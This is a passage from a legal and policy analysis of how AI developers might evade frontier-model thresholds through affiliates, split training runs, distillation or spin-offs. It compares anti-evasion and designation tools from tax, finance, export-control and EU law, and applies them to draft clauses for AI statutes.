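If a signatory spins off its research lab as an independent company and gives the shares to its investors, the new company has made no commitments. A size test could also miss it. The FRONTIER Act's definitions, for example, have no rule on whether a spun-off lab inherits its former parent's 36 months of spending, so the count for a lab with thousands of experienced staff might restart at zero. The bill does require a large developer to renew its registration when it transfers ownership of a frontier model,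 which would at least alert the government to the transfer.

### What lists do well

A list of named companies is quick to write, and everyone knows who is on it. The Accord took about a week, while the FRONTIER Act is still being rewritten five months after its introduction. A list can also include companies that a threshold would miss or that a single government would struggle to reach. The Seoul commitments applied to companies whose models had used far fewer than 10^26 operations, and they had Chinese and Emirati signatories.

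Voluntary promises can later become law. California now requires large developers to have the kind of safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul, and it can fine a company for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Violations are also harder to prove when a framework is vague, so making the promises binding gives companies a reason to promise less.

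Lists of named companies work best when a few companies account for most of the risk and want to be seen cooperating, but they work badly against a company that gains customers by avoiding the cost of safety work. The voluntary commitments made so far have probably been too lenient to drive much business away from the signatories, but stricter ones would give companies more reason to stay off the list.

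A proposal in Lawfare would require all frontier developers to join a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. American securities brokers already work under one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Developers would have to follow the AI body's rules, with appeals to the agency and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body or that its rules would stifle development. Compulsory membership would cover Microsoft and Amazon if they counted as frontier developers, but that term would still need a definition, which would face the same problems as compute, revenue and spending tests.

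## Substance-over-form tests and anti-evasion clauses

Lawmakers usually respond to regulatory arbitrage with a substance-over-form test or an anti-evasion clause. A substance-over-form test classifies an arrangement by what it does, regardless of its label. An anti-evasion clause extends a rule to arrangements made to escape it. The examples in the table differ mainly in whether they require proof of motive.

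| Tool | What decides the case | Who has to establish it | Does motive matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic substance doctrine (US tax) | A real change in the taxpayer's position and a substantial purpose apart from tax | Usually the taxpayer | Yes |
| Consolidation (US accounting) | Control of a vehicle and a significant share of its losses or gains | The company, with its auditor | No |
| Swaps anti-evasion rules (US) | Wilful evasion | The regulator | Yes |
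| Volcker rule (US banking) | An activity that works as an evasion | The regulator | Not necessarily |
| Anti-structuring law (US) | Arranging cash transactions to avoid a report | The prosecutor | Yes |
| Affiliates rule (US export controls, suspended) | Ownership of 50% or more by listed parties | The exporter | No |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 13 (EU) | Splitting a service to stay below size thresholds | The European Commission | Yes, but the Commission has another route |

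### Economic substance in tax law

American courts have long refused tax benefits to transactions that follow the letter of the tax code but serve no purpose besides reducing tax. Congress wrote this economic substance doctrine into the code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction qualifies for the tax benefit only if it changes the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" apart from its federal income tax effects and the taxpayer has a "substantial purpose" for it apart from those effects.

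The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the doctrine in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026). Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, wanted to sell its stake in a Belgian business to its British parent company without paying tax on the gain. It first took three internal steps that created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. Those earnings let it treat its gain on the sale as a dividend for tax purposes and claim a $2.4 billion deduction. The three steps and the sale took place within four days in December 2018. The company later sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

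Liberty Global argued that each step complied with the code and that some were ordinary business transactions, such as choosing how to classify a subsidiary for tax. The court judged the four steps as one plan because the statute defines a transaction to include a series of transactions. It reasoned that if one ordinary step could protect a whole plan, tax advisers would add one to every scheme. It upheld the decision to disregard the first three steps, which left the gain taxable.

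The government had an unusually easy case because Liberty Global had admitted that the three internal steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) points out that the decision therefore doesn't show how the two-part test works when a company disputes the facts. Covington's lawyers had filed a brief supporting Liberty Global, but they are right about this limit.

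According to Tax Controversy 360's *IRS Changes Position on Approval for Assertion of Codified Economic Substance Doctrine* (2022), a taxpayer who loses under the doctrine owes a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if it did not disclose the transaction. The penalty applies even if the taxpayer acted in good faith.

### Who controls a vehicle and bears its losses

Consolidation means including another entity's assets and debts in a company's own accounts. Before 2008, the American rule for consolidating vehicles such as conduits depended largely on who would absorb most of a vehicle's expected losses, so banks kept conduits off their balance sheets by selling small loss-absorbing notes.

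In 2009, the body that sets American accounting standards replaced that calculation with a test of control and exposure. A company must now consolidate a vehicle if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's performance and could bear losses or receive benefits that are significant to the vehicle. It must keep reassessing this and ignore contract terms that have no real effect. A bank that chose a conduit's assets and guaranteed its debt could not avoid consolidation by selling a small note, because it would still have control and most of the risk.

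Citigroup alone added about $137 billion of assets to its balance sheet when it adopted the new standards in January 2010. Bank regulators also ended the special treatment that had let banks leave consolidated conduits out of their capital calculations, and neither change required anyone to prove why a bank had set up a conduit.

The test is weaker when control is divided. If unrelated companies share power over a vehicle, so that each must consent to the main decisions, none of them has to consolidate it. Two AI developers could share control of a training project in the same way.

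### Anti-evasion rules for swaps and bank trading

After the 2008 crisis, Congress told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission to cover transactions structured to escape the new swaps rules. Under the resulting regulation, a transaction "willfully structured to evade" those rules counts as a swap, whatever its written form. Another regulation bans using activities outside the United States to evade the swaps rules.

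The regulator has to prove wilful evasion, which is difficult when a company has several motives. In its guidance, the regulator accepts that a company with a legitimate business purpose will weigh regulatory costs along with other costs. This protects ordinary planning but also gives a careful company an easy explanation for evasion.

In 2023 the regulator used the ban on foreign evasion, apparently for the first time, against the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It alleged that Binance had helped valuable American customers hide their location, and it quoted employees' internal messages, which were clearer evidence than most companies leave. Binance settled for $2.7 billion, which also covered several other alleged violations.

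The Volcker rule, which bars banks from most trading for their own profit and from most dealings with hedge funds, uses an easier test. If a regulator has reasonable cause to believe that an activity "functions as an evasion", it must order the bank to stop, after notice and a hearing. The regulator can therefore act on the activity's effect without proving intent. No prominent public order seems to be based on this clause, so it's hard to say how well it works. The clause may deter evasion, or examiners may settle most problems in private.

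### Splitting up cash transactions

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A customer could avoid the report by depositing $9,000 at a time, so Congress made it a crime in 1986 to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The ban applies even if every transaction is below $10,000 and the money was legally obtained.

Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, tried to pay $100,000 of it in cash. When the casino told him it had to report cash transactions over $10,000, he went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than that amount. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved he knew that splitting up transactions to avoid a report, known as structuring, was itself a crime. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the person knew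 about the reporting rule and meant to avoid it.

The ban is useful because a run of payments just below a known figure is easy to spot, but the same pattern can have an innocent cause. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized money from many small businesses whose deposits looked suspicious. A 2017 review by the Treasury's tax inspector general found that most of the cases it sampled involved legally earned money. The IRS had already narrowed its seizure policy in 2014, and Congress wrote limits into law in 2019.

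### Ownership and the 50 percent affiliates rule

The US Entity List names foreign companies and other parties that exporters generally can't supply with controlled goods and technology without a licence. Until 2025, a listed company's branches shared its restrictions, but a legally separate subsidiary did not unless the government listed it too. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the list, said in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (Federal Register, 2025) that this approach made it easier for listed companies to escape the restrictions by creating new companies. The Bureau then had to publish further rules naming them.

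The affiliates rule would automatically extend the restrictions to any non-US company in which listed parties together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. In an example from National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, two listed companies with stakes of 30% and 20% would bring a third company under the rule.

Exporters have to find out who owns their customers, and they can be liable for a mistake even if they acted in good faith. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but can't determine how much, it must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exemption that applies.

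The rule is currently suspended. It took effect on 29 September 2025, and the Bureau suspended it six weeks later as part of a trade deal in which China suspended export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). On 9 November 2026, the Bureau extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports. The rule will apply again unchanged after that date unless the Bureau acts. Six weeks is too short to judge its effect, but the US Treasury has used a similar test for financial sanctions for many years.

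An ownership test is easier to apply than a test of motive, but it creates another threshold that companies can stay below. A listed company could escape the automatic rule by cutting its stake in a subsidiary from 50% to 49% while keeping control through board seats. The Bureau treats a large minority stake as a warning sign that exporters should investigate, and it can still list the subsidiary by name.

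### Splitting a digital service

Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act bars a platform company from splitting a service "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to circumvent the Act's size thresholds. If a company does so anyway, the European Commission can still bring it under the Act by a separate decision.

A dispute over Apple's Safari browser shows why it helps to have a second route that doesn't depend on a company's motive. In 2023, Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, for phones, tablets and computers, and that only the phone version was large enough to be regulated under the EU's Digital Markets Act. The European Commission treated them as a single service because people used them for the same purpose. It relied on the Act's method for defining a service, so it did not have to prove why Apple had counted three browsers.

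### Four clauses for AI laws

Lawmakers could adapt these tools into four clauses. The sample wording below is only illustrative.

A clause combining affiliates could read: "A developer's training compute, revenue and spending include those of its affiliates." The American texts already combine affiliates when measuring company size, but they do not clearly do so for training compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and its sister company adds 4 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but neither subsidiary has used more than 10^26. Neither would therefore be a frontier developer in California or New York, so their parent company's revenue would be irrelevant.

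The clause also has to define an affiliate. Suppose a company owns 40% of a laboratory, decides which models the laboratory trains and has the exclusive right to sell them. A 50% ownership test would treat the two as separate. A test based on consolidation would combine them, because the company controls the main decisions and receives much of the benefit. The law could treat 50% ownership as an automatic trigger and apply the consolidation test to smaller stakes.

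An anti-evasion clause could treat training under a common plan as one run: "Training that two or more people carry out under a common plan to produce one model counts as one run, and each of them is a developer of that model." This follows the tax code's treatment of a series of transactions. Evidence of a plan could include a contract signed before training began, a coordinated schedule or an agreement to share revenue. The same should apply if a developer distributes a run across several sites or companies, since the total compute is unchanged.

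The clause should set a minimum contribution, because otherwise it might accidentally treat a cloud company or a small data supplier as a developer. It should also add up repeated small contributions. Pistillo and Villalobos's proposed 15% test for fine-tuning does this by counting compute used "in one instance or in the aggregate". They estimate that reaching 15% would cost more than $15 million for a model at the 10^26 threshold, so few small developers would do so.

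**Attributing a student to its teacher.** "A model trained mainly on the outputs of an affiliate's frontier model is also a frontier model, unless its developer shows that it lacks the teacher's dangerous capabilities." Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a stricter version, in which a student would have the same duties as its teacher if the teacher passed the threshold, regardless of how much compute the student took or whether the teacher was released.

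Their stricter version would catch a student model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, which their alternative, a tenfold lower threshold, would miss in the US. But it would also cover a tiny model that learned only to sort emails, and it would be hard to apply to an unrelated developer, who may not know how much compute the teacher model took. Limiting automatic attribution to affiliates avoids the second problem, but it would not deal with a company that copies a rival's model. Letting the developer present test results spares harmless models.

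A purpose test could read: "If a main purpose of an arrangement is to stay below a threshold, and the arrangement makes no meaningful difference to a model's capabilities or risks, the duties apply as they would above the threshold." This clause is narrower than the tax doctrine, where failing either half of the test is enough. It would not cover a developer that chose a smaller model partly to avoid an audit if the model was meaningfully less capable.

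The clause has to specify a result because a court can't undo evasion of an AI rule by recalculating, as it can with a tax bill. In Liberty Global's case, a court can ignore the company's internal steps and work out the tax on the sale. If a developer stops a training run early, a court has no larger model to substitute for the smaller one, so the law must apply the duties to the model that exists.

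Existing AI laws contain parts of these clauses:

| Clause | Closest rule in AI law | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Combine affiliates | Revenue in the three state laws; revenue and spending in the FRONTIER Act | Affiliates' training compute |
| Common plan | The EU counts work done on a provider's behalf | Partners that each act for themselves |
| Student and teacher | New York's original law, before the 2026 amendment | No current equivalent in New York |
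| Purpose test | None in the California or New York laws, or in the EU's model rules | Deliberate avoidance in general |

The recitals of the EU AI Act cite preventing circumvention as a reason to cover some foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but that is not a general anti-evasion clause. California's vetoed SB 1047 went further and would have required courts to look past a corporate structure if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably used it to avoid liability and it would also frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. That clause dealt with who would pay after a violation and would not have changed which models the bill covered.

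### Four test cases

Suppose an American law has a threshold of 10^26 operations and includes all four draft clauses.

- **An affiliate distils a covered model.** A company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations for internal use. Its subsidiary distils a student with 5 × 10^24 and sells it.
- **A company stops just below the threshold.** It plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations but stops at 9.5 × 10^25 because the model is improving too slowly to justify the cost.
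- **Two firms divide the training.** They sign a contract under which one trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and the other adds 5 × 10^25. They have no common owner.
- **A start-up adapts an open model.** It downloads a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22 for legal work.

| Case | Combine affiliates | Common plan | Student and teacher | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
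| Affiliate distils a model | Links the companies but doesn't cover the student | Doesn't apply | Covers the student unless tests clear it | Probably doesn't apply |
| Company stops for cost reasons | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Two firms divide training | Doesn't apply | Covers both firms | Doesn't apply | Applies only with proof of motive |
| Start-up adapts an open model | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

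The subsidiary probably has a good commercial reason to distil the teacher, so a purpose test would be a poor way to cover the student. The attribution clause works because it depends on whether the student has inherited dangerous capabilities, regardless of motive.

The company that stopped early saved 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or about $17.5 million to $25 million at the 2024 prices cited earlier. That saving alone could easily explain the decision. But if the company had told its engineers in an internal memo to stop because passing 10^26 would require an audit, a rule modelled on the cash-structuring ban would catch it, because it acted to avoid the duties. The draft purpose test would catch it only if the missing compute made no meaningful difference to the model.

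The narrower result seems right. A legislature that sets a threshold at 10^26 operations has chosen to exempt smaller training runs, and a developer that really trains a smaller model has complied with the law. If that model is still dangerous, the threshold is a poor measure of danger, and punishing the developer for its motive would not improve the threshold.

The case for intervention is stronger for the two firms. Their model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the contract shows that they planned this total. Under the California and New York laws, there might be no frontier developer. The common-plan clause would make both firms responsible. They could agree which of them would write the reports, but each should remain liable if the other failed to do so. The clause would not apply if the second firm had found the model online a year after its release and had no agreement with the first.

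The start-up should stay outside the rules, which requires careful wording. A clause covering any model "derived from" a frontier model would include it, along with thousands of other small adapters. The draft covers a student model only if its teacher is an affiliate's model. If the original developer had secretly financed and controlled the start-up so that it could sell a version without safeguards, the control test would make them affiliates. Their compute would then be counted together, and the start-up would have the same duties as the original developer.

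### Vagueness and fair notice

Critics of broad anti-evasion tests argue that companies can't tell in advance what is legal. Judge Allison Eid, who dissented in the tax case Liberty Global, wrote that the majority had given the government "a blank check" to attack transactions it dislikes. On 17 August 2026, the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case in *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026). Eid and two colleagues dissented from that order, saying that courts should first decide separately whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant, as the US Tax Court had held in 2025.

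The National Taxpayers Union, whose foundation supported Liberty Global in court, compares the tax agency's approach to "I know it when I see it" in *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit*. The law firm Davis Polk also concludes that the ruling gives little useful guidance in *Divided 10th Circuit Affirms District Court Economic Substance Doctrine*.

This objection is probably stronger for AI, because no court has decided what counts as a meaningful difference between two models, whereas tax lawyers have about ninety years of decisions on sham transactions. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that when a law's scope is unclear, some companies will do more than it requires and others will break it by mistake.

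Safe harbours, which describe conduct the regulator promises not to challenge, would help. One might cover a developer that fine-tunes an unconnected developer's published model using less than 1% of the model's original compute. The regulator should still be able to examine a wider plan that contains a protected step, as the court did in Liberty Global. Each safe harbour also creates another boundary, and some companies will design their work to fit inside it.

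Lawmakers can also make the consequences of uncertainty less severe. A regulator could first decide that a developer is covered, then give it 90 days to comply and fine it only if it ignores the decision or hides facts. Tax law sets a higher penalty for undisclosed transactions, and an AI law could similarly set a lower penalty for a developer that had described its arrangement to the regulator beforehand.

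### Proving intent and finding expert staff

Regulators often need internal documents to prove intent. Liberty Global made formal admissions, and Binance's employees wrote revealing messages. An AI company with good lawyers would be more careful. It could record a cost-based reason for every decision, and that reason might be true. A law that depends mainly on motive would then catch careless companies more often than well-advised ones.

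The affiliate, common-plan and attribution clauses are more useful than the purpose test because they depend on contracts, ownership records, training logs and test results that a regulator can ask to see. Developers should have to keep their original compute plans and any later changes, so that the regulator has evidence if it needs to examine a motive. A pattern of training runs just below a threshold could justify an inquiry, but the history of cash seizures is a good reason not to treat the pattern as proof.

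Even the more objective clauses require judgment, for example about whether two companies had a common plan or whether a student model has kept its teacher's dangerous abilities. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that agencies can usually gather technical expertise and update rules more easily than legislatures can. A statute could therefore set out the basic test and leave an agency to publish the detailed factors and worked examples.

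Advance rulings would let a developer describe a planned arrangement and learn whether the agency considered it covered. A ruling would bind the agency only if the description was accurate. The Internal Revenue Service issues such rulings on many tax questions but ordinarily refuses to rule on economic substance, so lawmakers can't assume that an agency will offer them. Advance rulings would be more practical in AI, where only a few dozen companies train models near the thresholds. Publishing the rulings, with trade secrets removed, would also give other developers the examples they now lack.

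New York may have an advantage here because its amended law places the state's new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department's staff have long experience of tracing who controls a company, though the office will still need people who understand model training.

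## Catch-all activity rules and designation powers

Anti-evasion clauses cover people who are trying to escape a rule, but not a developer that reaches a dangerous capability with 10^24 operations because its methods are efficient. Regulators have two other ways to cover what a numerical threshold misses. A catch-all activity rule imposes a duty on anyone who carries out a given activity, whatever their size. A designation power lets a regulator decide to bring a particular firm or model under a rule.

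### Orange groves and the Howey test

In the 1940s, the W. J. Howey Company sold strips of Florida orange grove, mostly to people who lived in other states and knew nothing about growing fruit. Most buyers also signed a contract under which a sister company tended the trees, sold the oranges and paid the buyers their share of the profits. Howey said it was selling land, but in 1946 the US Supreme Court ruled that it was selling securities and should have registered them.

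The Securities Act of 1933 lists "investment contracts" as securities but doesn't define them. Under the Supreme Court's definition, now called the Howey test, an arrangement is an investment contract if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The test applies to anyone who sells such a scheme, on any scale. Courts have since applied it to whisky in casks, chinchilla breeding and cryptocurrency tokens without Congress having to add them to the list.

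Rulings under a test this broad are harder to predict. In July 2023, a federal judge in New York ruled that the company Ripple's sales of its token to institutions were investment contracts, but that its sales to anonymous buyers on exchanges were not. Less than three weeks later, another judge in the same court rejected that distinction in a different case.

Securities law limits the burden by separating a heavy duty, registration, from a light one, the ban on fraud. A company can often avoid registration, for instance by selling only to wealthy investors, but the ban on fraud still applies to its sales. AI laws could likewise impose a light duty on nearly everyone and heavier ones on fewer developers.

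### Sorting firms by what they do

In 2013, the Financial Stability Board published a framework that sorts non-bank firms by five economic functions, regardless of legal form or name. The Board's "narrow measure" of non-bank finance uses the same functions.

| Economic function | Typical example |
|---|---|
| Managing pooled investments that investors could rush to withdraw | Money market fund |
| Lending with short-term funding | Finance company |
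| Trading or dealing with short-term funding or clients' assets | Securities broker |
| Helping others to lend by guaranteeing or insuring the debt | Credit insurer |
| Packaging loans into securities to raise funding | Bank-sponsored conduit |

A conduit belongs in the last row whatever its sponsor calls it. National authorities then choose from a set of tools for each function, such as limits on withdrawals from a fund. The Board can't make them use these tools, so the framework is more useful for noticing a new kind of firm than for controlling it.

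### MetLife and GE Capital

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can put a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. This requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary's. The Council designated AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential that September and the insurer MetLife in December 2014.

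MetLife sued, and a federal judge cancelled its designation in March 2016. The Council had said in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but the judge found that it had assumed MetLife's distress and considered only the consequences. The judge also found that the Council had assumed MetLife's failure would seriously harm other firms without estimating their losses, and had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018, under a new administration.

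GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, shed its designation by shrinking. In April 2015, General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business. By the time the Council lifted the designation in June 2016, GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half and depended much less on short-term funding. Supervision gave it a reason to shrink, but investors had also wanted General Electric to focus on its industrial businesses.

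The company had become less dangerous, which was the purpose of the power, but the loans it sold still existed. Wells Fargo, a regulated bank, bought some of them. The manager of Canada's national pension fund bought a large business that lent to companies owned by private equity funds, so that lending stayed outside the banking system.

The Council lifted AIG's designation in 2017 and Prudential's in 2018, which left no company designated under this power. In 2019 it required itself to weigh costs and the likelihood of distress before designating any company, and in 2023, after another change of administration, it dropped both requirements. The use of a designation power can therefore depend heavily on who holds office, even if the power remains in the statute.

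### Designation under the EU AI Act

The European Commission uses seven criteria from Annex XIII of the AI Act to decide whether to add a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to the systemic-risk category. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* groups these criteria into technical inputs, tested capabilities and other considerations such as the number of users. The technical inputs are parameters, training data and compute. The Commission also considers the kinds of input and output a model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two criteria are the model's reach among businesses and its number of registered end users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

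A model can be designated if it has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of models in the top category, so wide use can count as well as technical strength. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, it scores close to the leading models, and 30,000 European businesses use it. The Commission would have a good case for designating it, even though its training used less than half the threshold compute.

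The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. A provider must wait at least six months after the decision to request reassessment, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider can ask again after another six months. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The right to reassessment is valuable because the Act measures capability against the most advanced models, and a model near the frontier may be well behind it a year later.

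There is no public sign that the Commission has designated any model below the threshold. In October 2026, it was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to its August information requests, according to Arab48's Arabic-language article *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

The Commission also has to find these models. Providers don't have to notify it about models below 10^25 FLOP, and the open-source exemption means many providers don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities. The Commission may therefore know least about efficient open-weight models, which are some of the most likely candidates for designation. Its experts can download and test those models, but only after release.

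The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). That law's threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it answers users' queries, partly by searching the web. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search function, so the decision was easy to foresee. The Commission can revoke such a designation if a service stays below the threshold for a year. Providers have much less warning under Annex XIII, because nobody has published how the Commission would weigh the annex's seven criteria against each other.

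### The June 2026 executive order

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber capabilities. Models that reach a certain level become "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones qualify, after consulting other officials.

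Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order says its frontier-model section doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. The order sets no minimum for compute or company size, so a small distilled model could qualify. But its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the order wouldn't cover a model whose only dangerous capabilities were in biology.

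The administration finished the detailed framework in August but kept it private. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). In August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

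The framework reportedly covers closed-source models that are state of the art and present a national security risk. But a person familiar with the official briefing said that neither "state of the art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models. If so, a developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's parameters, which is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

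Some open-weight developers dislike the exclusion because customers may prefer models that seem to have government approval. In finance, business tends to move to where regulation is lighter, but here a company might lose customers by being excluded.

A developer can decline to share its model but can't see or contest the benchmark, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that the government could widen or narrow its review without public notice. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well or badly on them, but that doesn't justify hiding the general criteria or the reasons for a decision.

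The NSA director also sets the standard and decides who meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models first and government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money.

### Political pressure

The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models on 12 June, ten days after the order. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group. OpenAI received approval for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

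The Center, a progressive advocacy group and a frequent critic of the administration, argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published in June by the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion about licensing. A developer in OpenAI's position had good reason to doubt that a request was entirely voluntary, although the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic.

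The export controls came from separate legal powers, so a better definition of "covered frontier model" would not have prevented them. The Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

### Testing a model to learn whether to test it

A capability trigger applies a duty to models that can do something dangerous. The broad definition in the revoked 2023 US executive order on AI contained one. It covered models that performed well at tasks such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or enabling powerful cyberattacks. But until the Commerce Department wrote detailed criteria, the order's reporting duties depended on compute. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

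California's vetoed SB 1047 moved in the same direction. Its May 2024 version had an alternative test based on expected performance, which would have covered efficient models that fell below the compute threshold. As *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, the final version replaced this test with a minimum cost of $100 million, which a model had to meet as well as the compute threshold. This would have excluded cheaper models even if they met the compute threshold.

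A capability trigger can also make the duty to test depend on a test result. Suppose a law requires safety tests for any model that can help someone make a biological weapon. A developer usually can't tell whether its model has this ability without testing it. If the duty starts only after a positive result, it applies only to developers who had already chosen to test. Requiring every developer to test would include a student who fine-tunes a small chatbot.

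Heim and Koessler (2024) propose two steps. The first is a compute threshold, which costs almost nothing to apply. Developers would have to evaluate any model above it. The second step uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, so the developer of a large but harmless model would have few further duties.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives a reason to set this threshold low. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, but performance rose sharply in models trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If dangerous abilities can appear as suddenly, evaluations have to start well below the level of compute at which regulators expect them.

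The main argument for the filter is cost. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* warns that testing every new model would mean thousands of evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, which many start-ups couldn't afford. Suppose developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, 30 of them above the compute threshold, and each full evaluation costs $1 million. Suppose also that ten of the models are dangerous, seven above the threshold and three below it.

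| Method | Total cost | Dangerous models found |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation of every model | $1 billion | 10 |
| Full evaluation above the compute threshold only | $30 million | 7 |
| The same, plus a $20,000 quick test for the rest and a full evaluation of the 20 most worrying | $69.4 million | 9 |

The numbers are invented, and the last row assumes that the quick test picks out two of the three dangerous small models. A real test might do worse, because some abilities appear only when a tester gives the model tools or fine-tunes it. But the example shows that regulators have options between ignoring small models and fully evaluating all of them. A public testing body could run the quick tests on released models so that small developers wouldn't have to pay for them.

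Critics doubt that the first step will keep working. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, written in spring 2024, shortly before Heim and Koessler's paper, points out that banks generally want to grow even if size brings more regulation, whereas compute is a cost that every developer wants to reduce. A threshold that rises with the frontier covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, while a fixed one eventually covers much of the industry. In July 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker objected that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, since smaller models often outperform larger ones.

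These criticisms are convincing against a law that relies on compute alone, but weaker against the two-step approach, which uses compute only to find the models where a new danger is likely to appear first. Transformer's article explicitly sets aside the question of what to do when the same danger spreads to smaller models. Quick tests and designation could deal with some of those models, though usually only after their release.

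### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Cost | Predictability | Speed | Exposure to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Low | High | Applies at once, but slow to correct | Mostly when lawmakers set the number |
| Catch-all activity rule | Low per company if the duty is light | Depends on the definition | Applies at once to new developers | Some, through the choice of whom to prosecute |
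| Designation | High for the regulator, low for companies it doesn't consider | Low without published criteria | Days to years | High |
| Capability trigger | High without a filter | Low before testing | As long as the tests take | Depends on who sets and runs the tests |

Speed and fairness conflict most in designation. The Council told MetLife in July 2013 that it was under detailed review and designated the company 17 months later. By the estimates cited earlier, the best open-weight models were only about four to seven months behind closed ones, so a designation that slow could come after anyone could download a model with the same capability. The Commerce Department moved against Anthropic's models much faster, but with little public explanation.

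A law could let a regulator impose duties in two stages. Within two weeks, the regulator could publish its reasons and impose light duties, such as testing the model and securing its parameters. Heavier duties would start only after the developer had a chance to respond, and a court could review both stages. If the regulator was wrong, the developer would have lost little more than the cost of some tests. Lawmakers should also require the regulator to consider the developer's costs from the start, since ignoring them was one of the mistakes that lost the government the MetLife case.

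### Duties that suit small developers

A catch-all duty must place little burden on the thousands of developers who will never cause serious harm. Incident reporting suits this because it requires almost no work until something goes wrong. The state laws already require it of smaller frontier developers, but only those above the compute threshold, so it isn't yet a catch-all rule.

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but the scope of this duty is unclear. The Act defines a "serious incident" for AI systems but not for the models inside them, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out.

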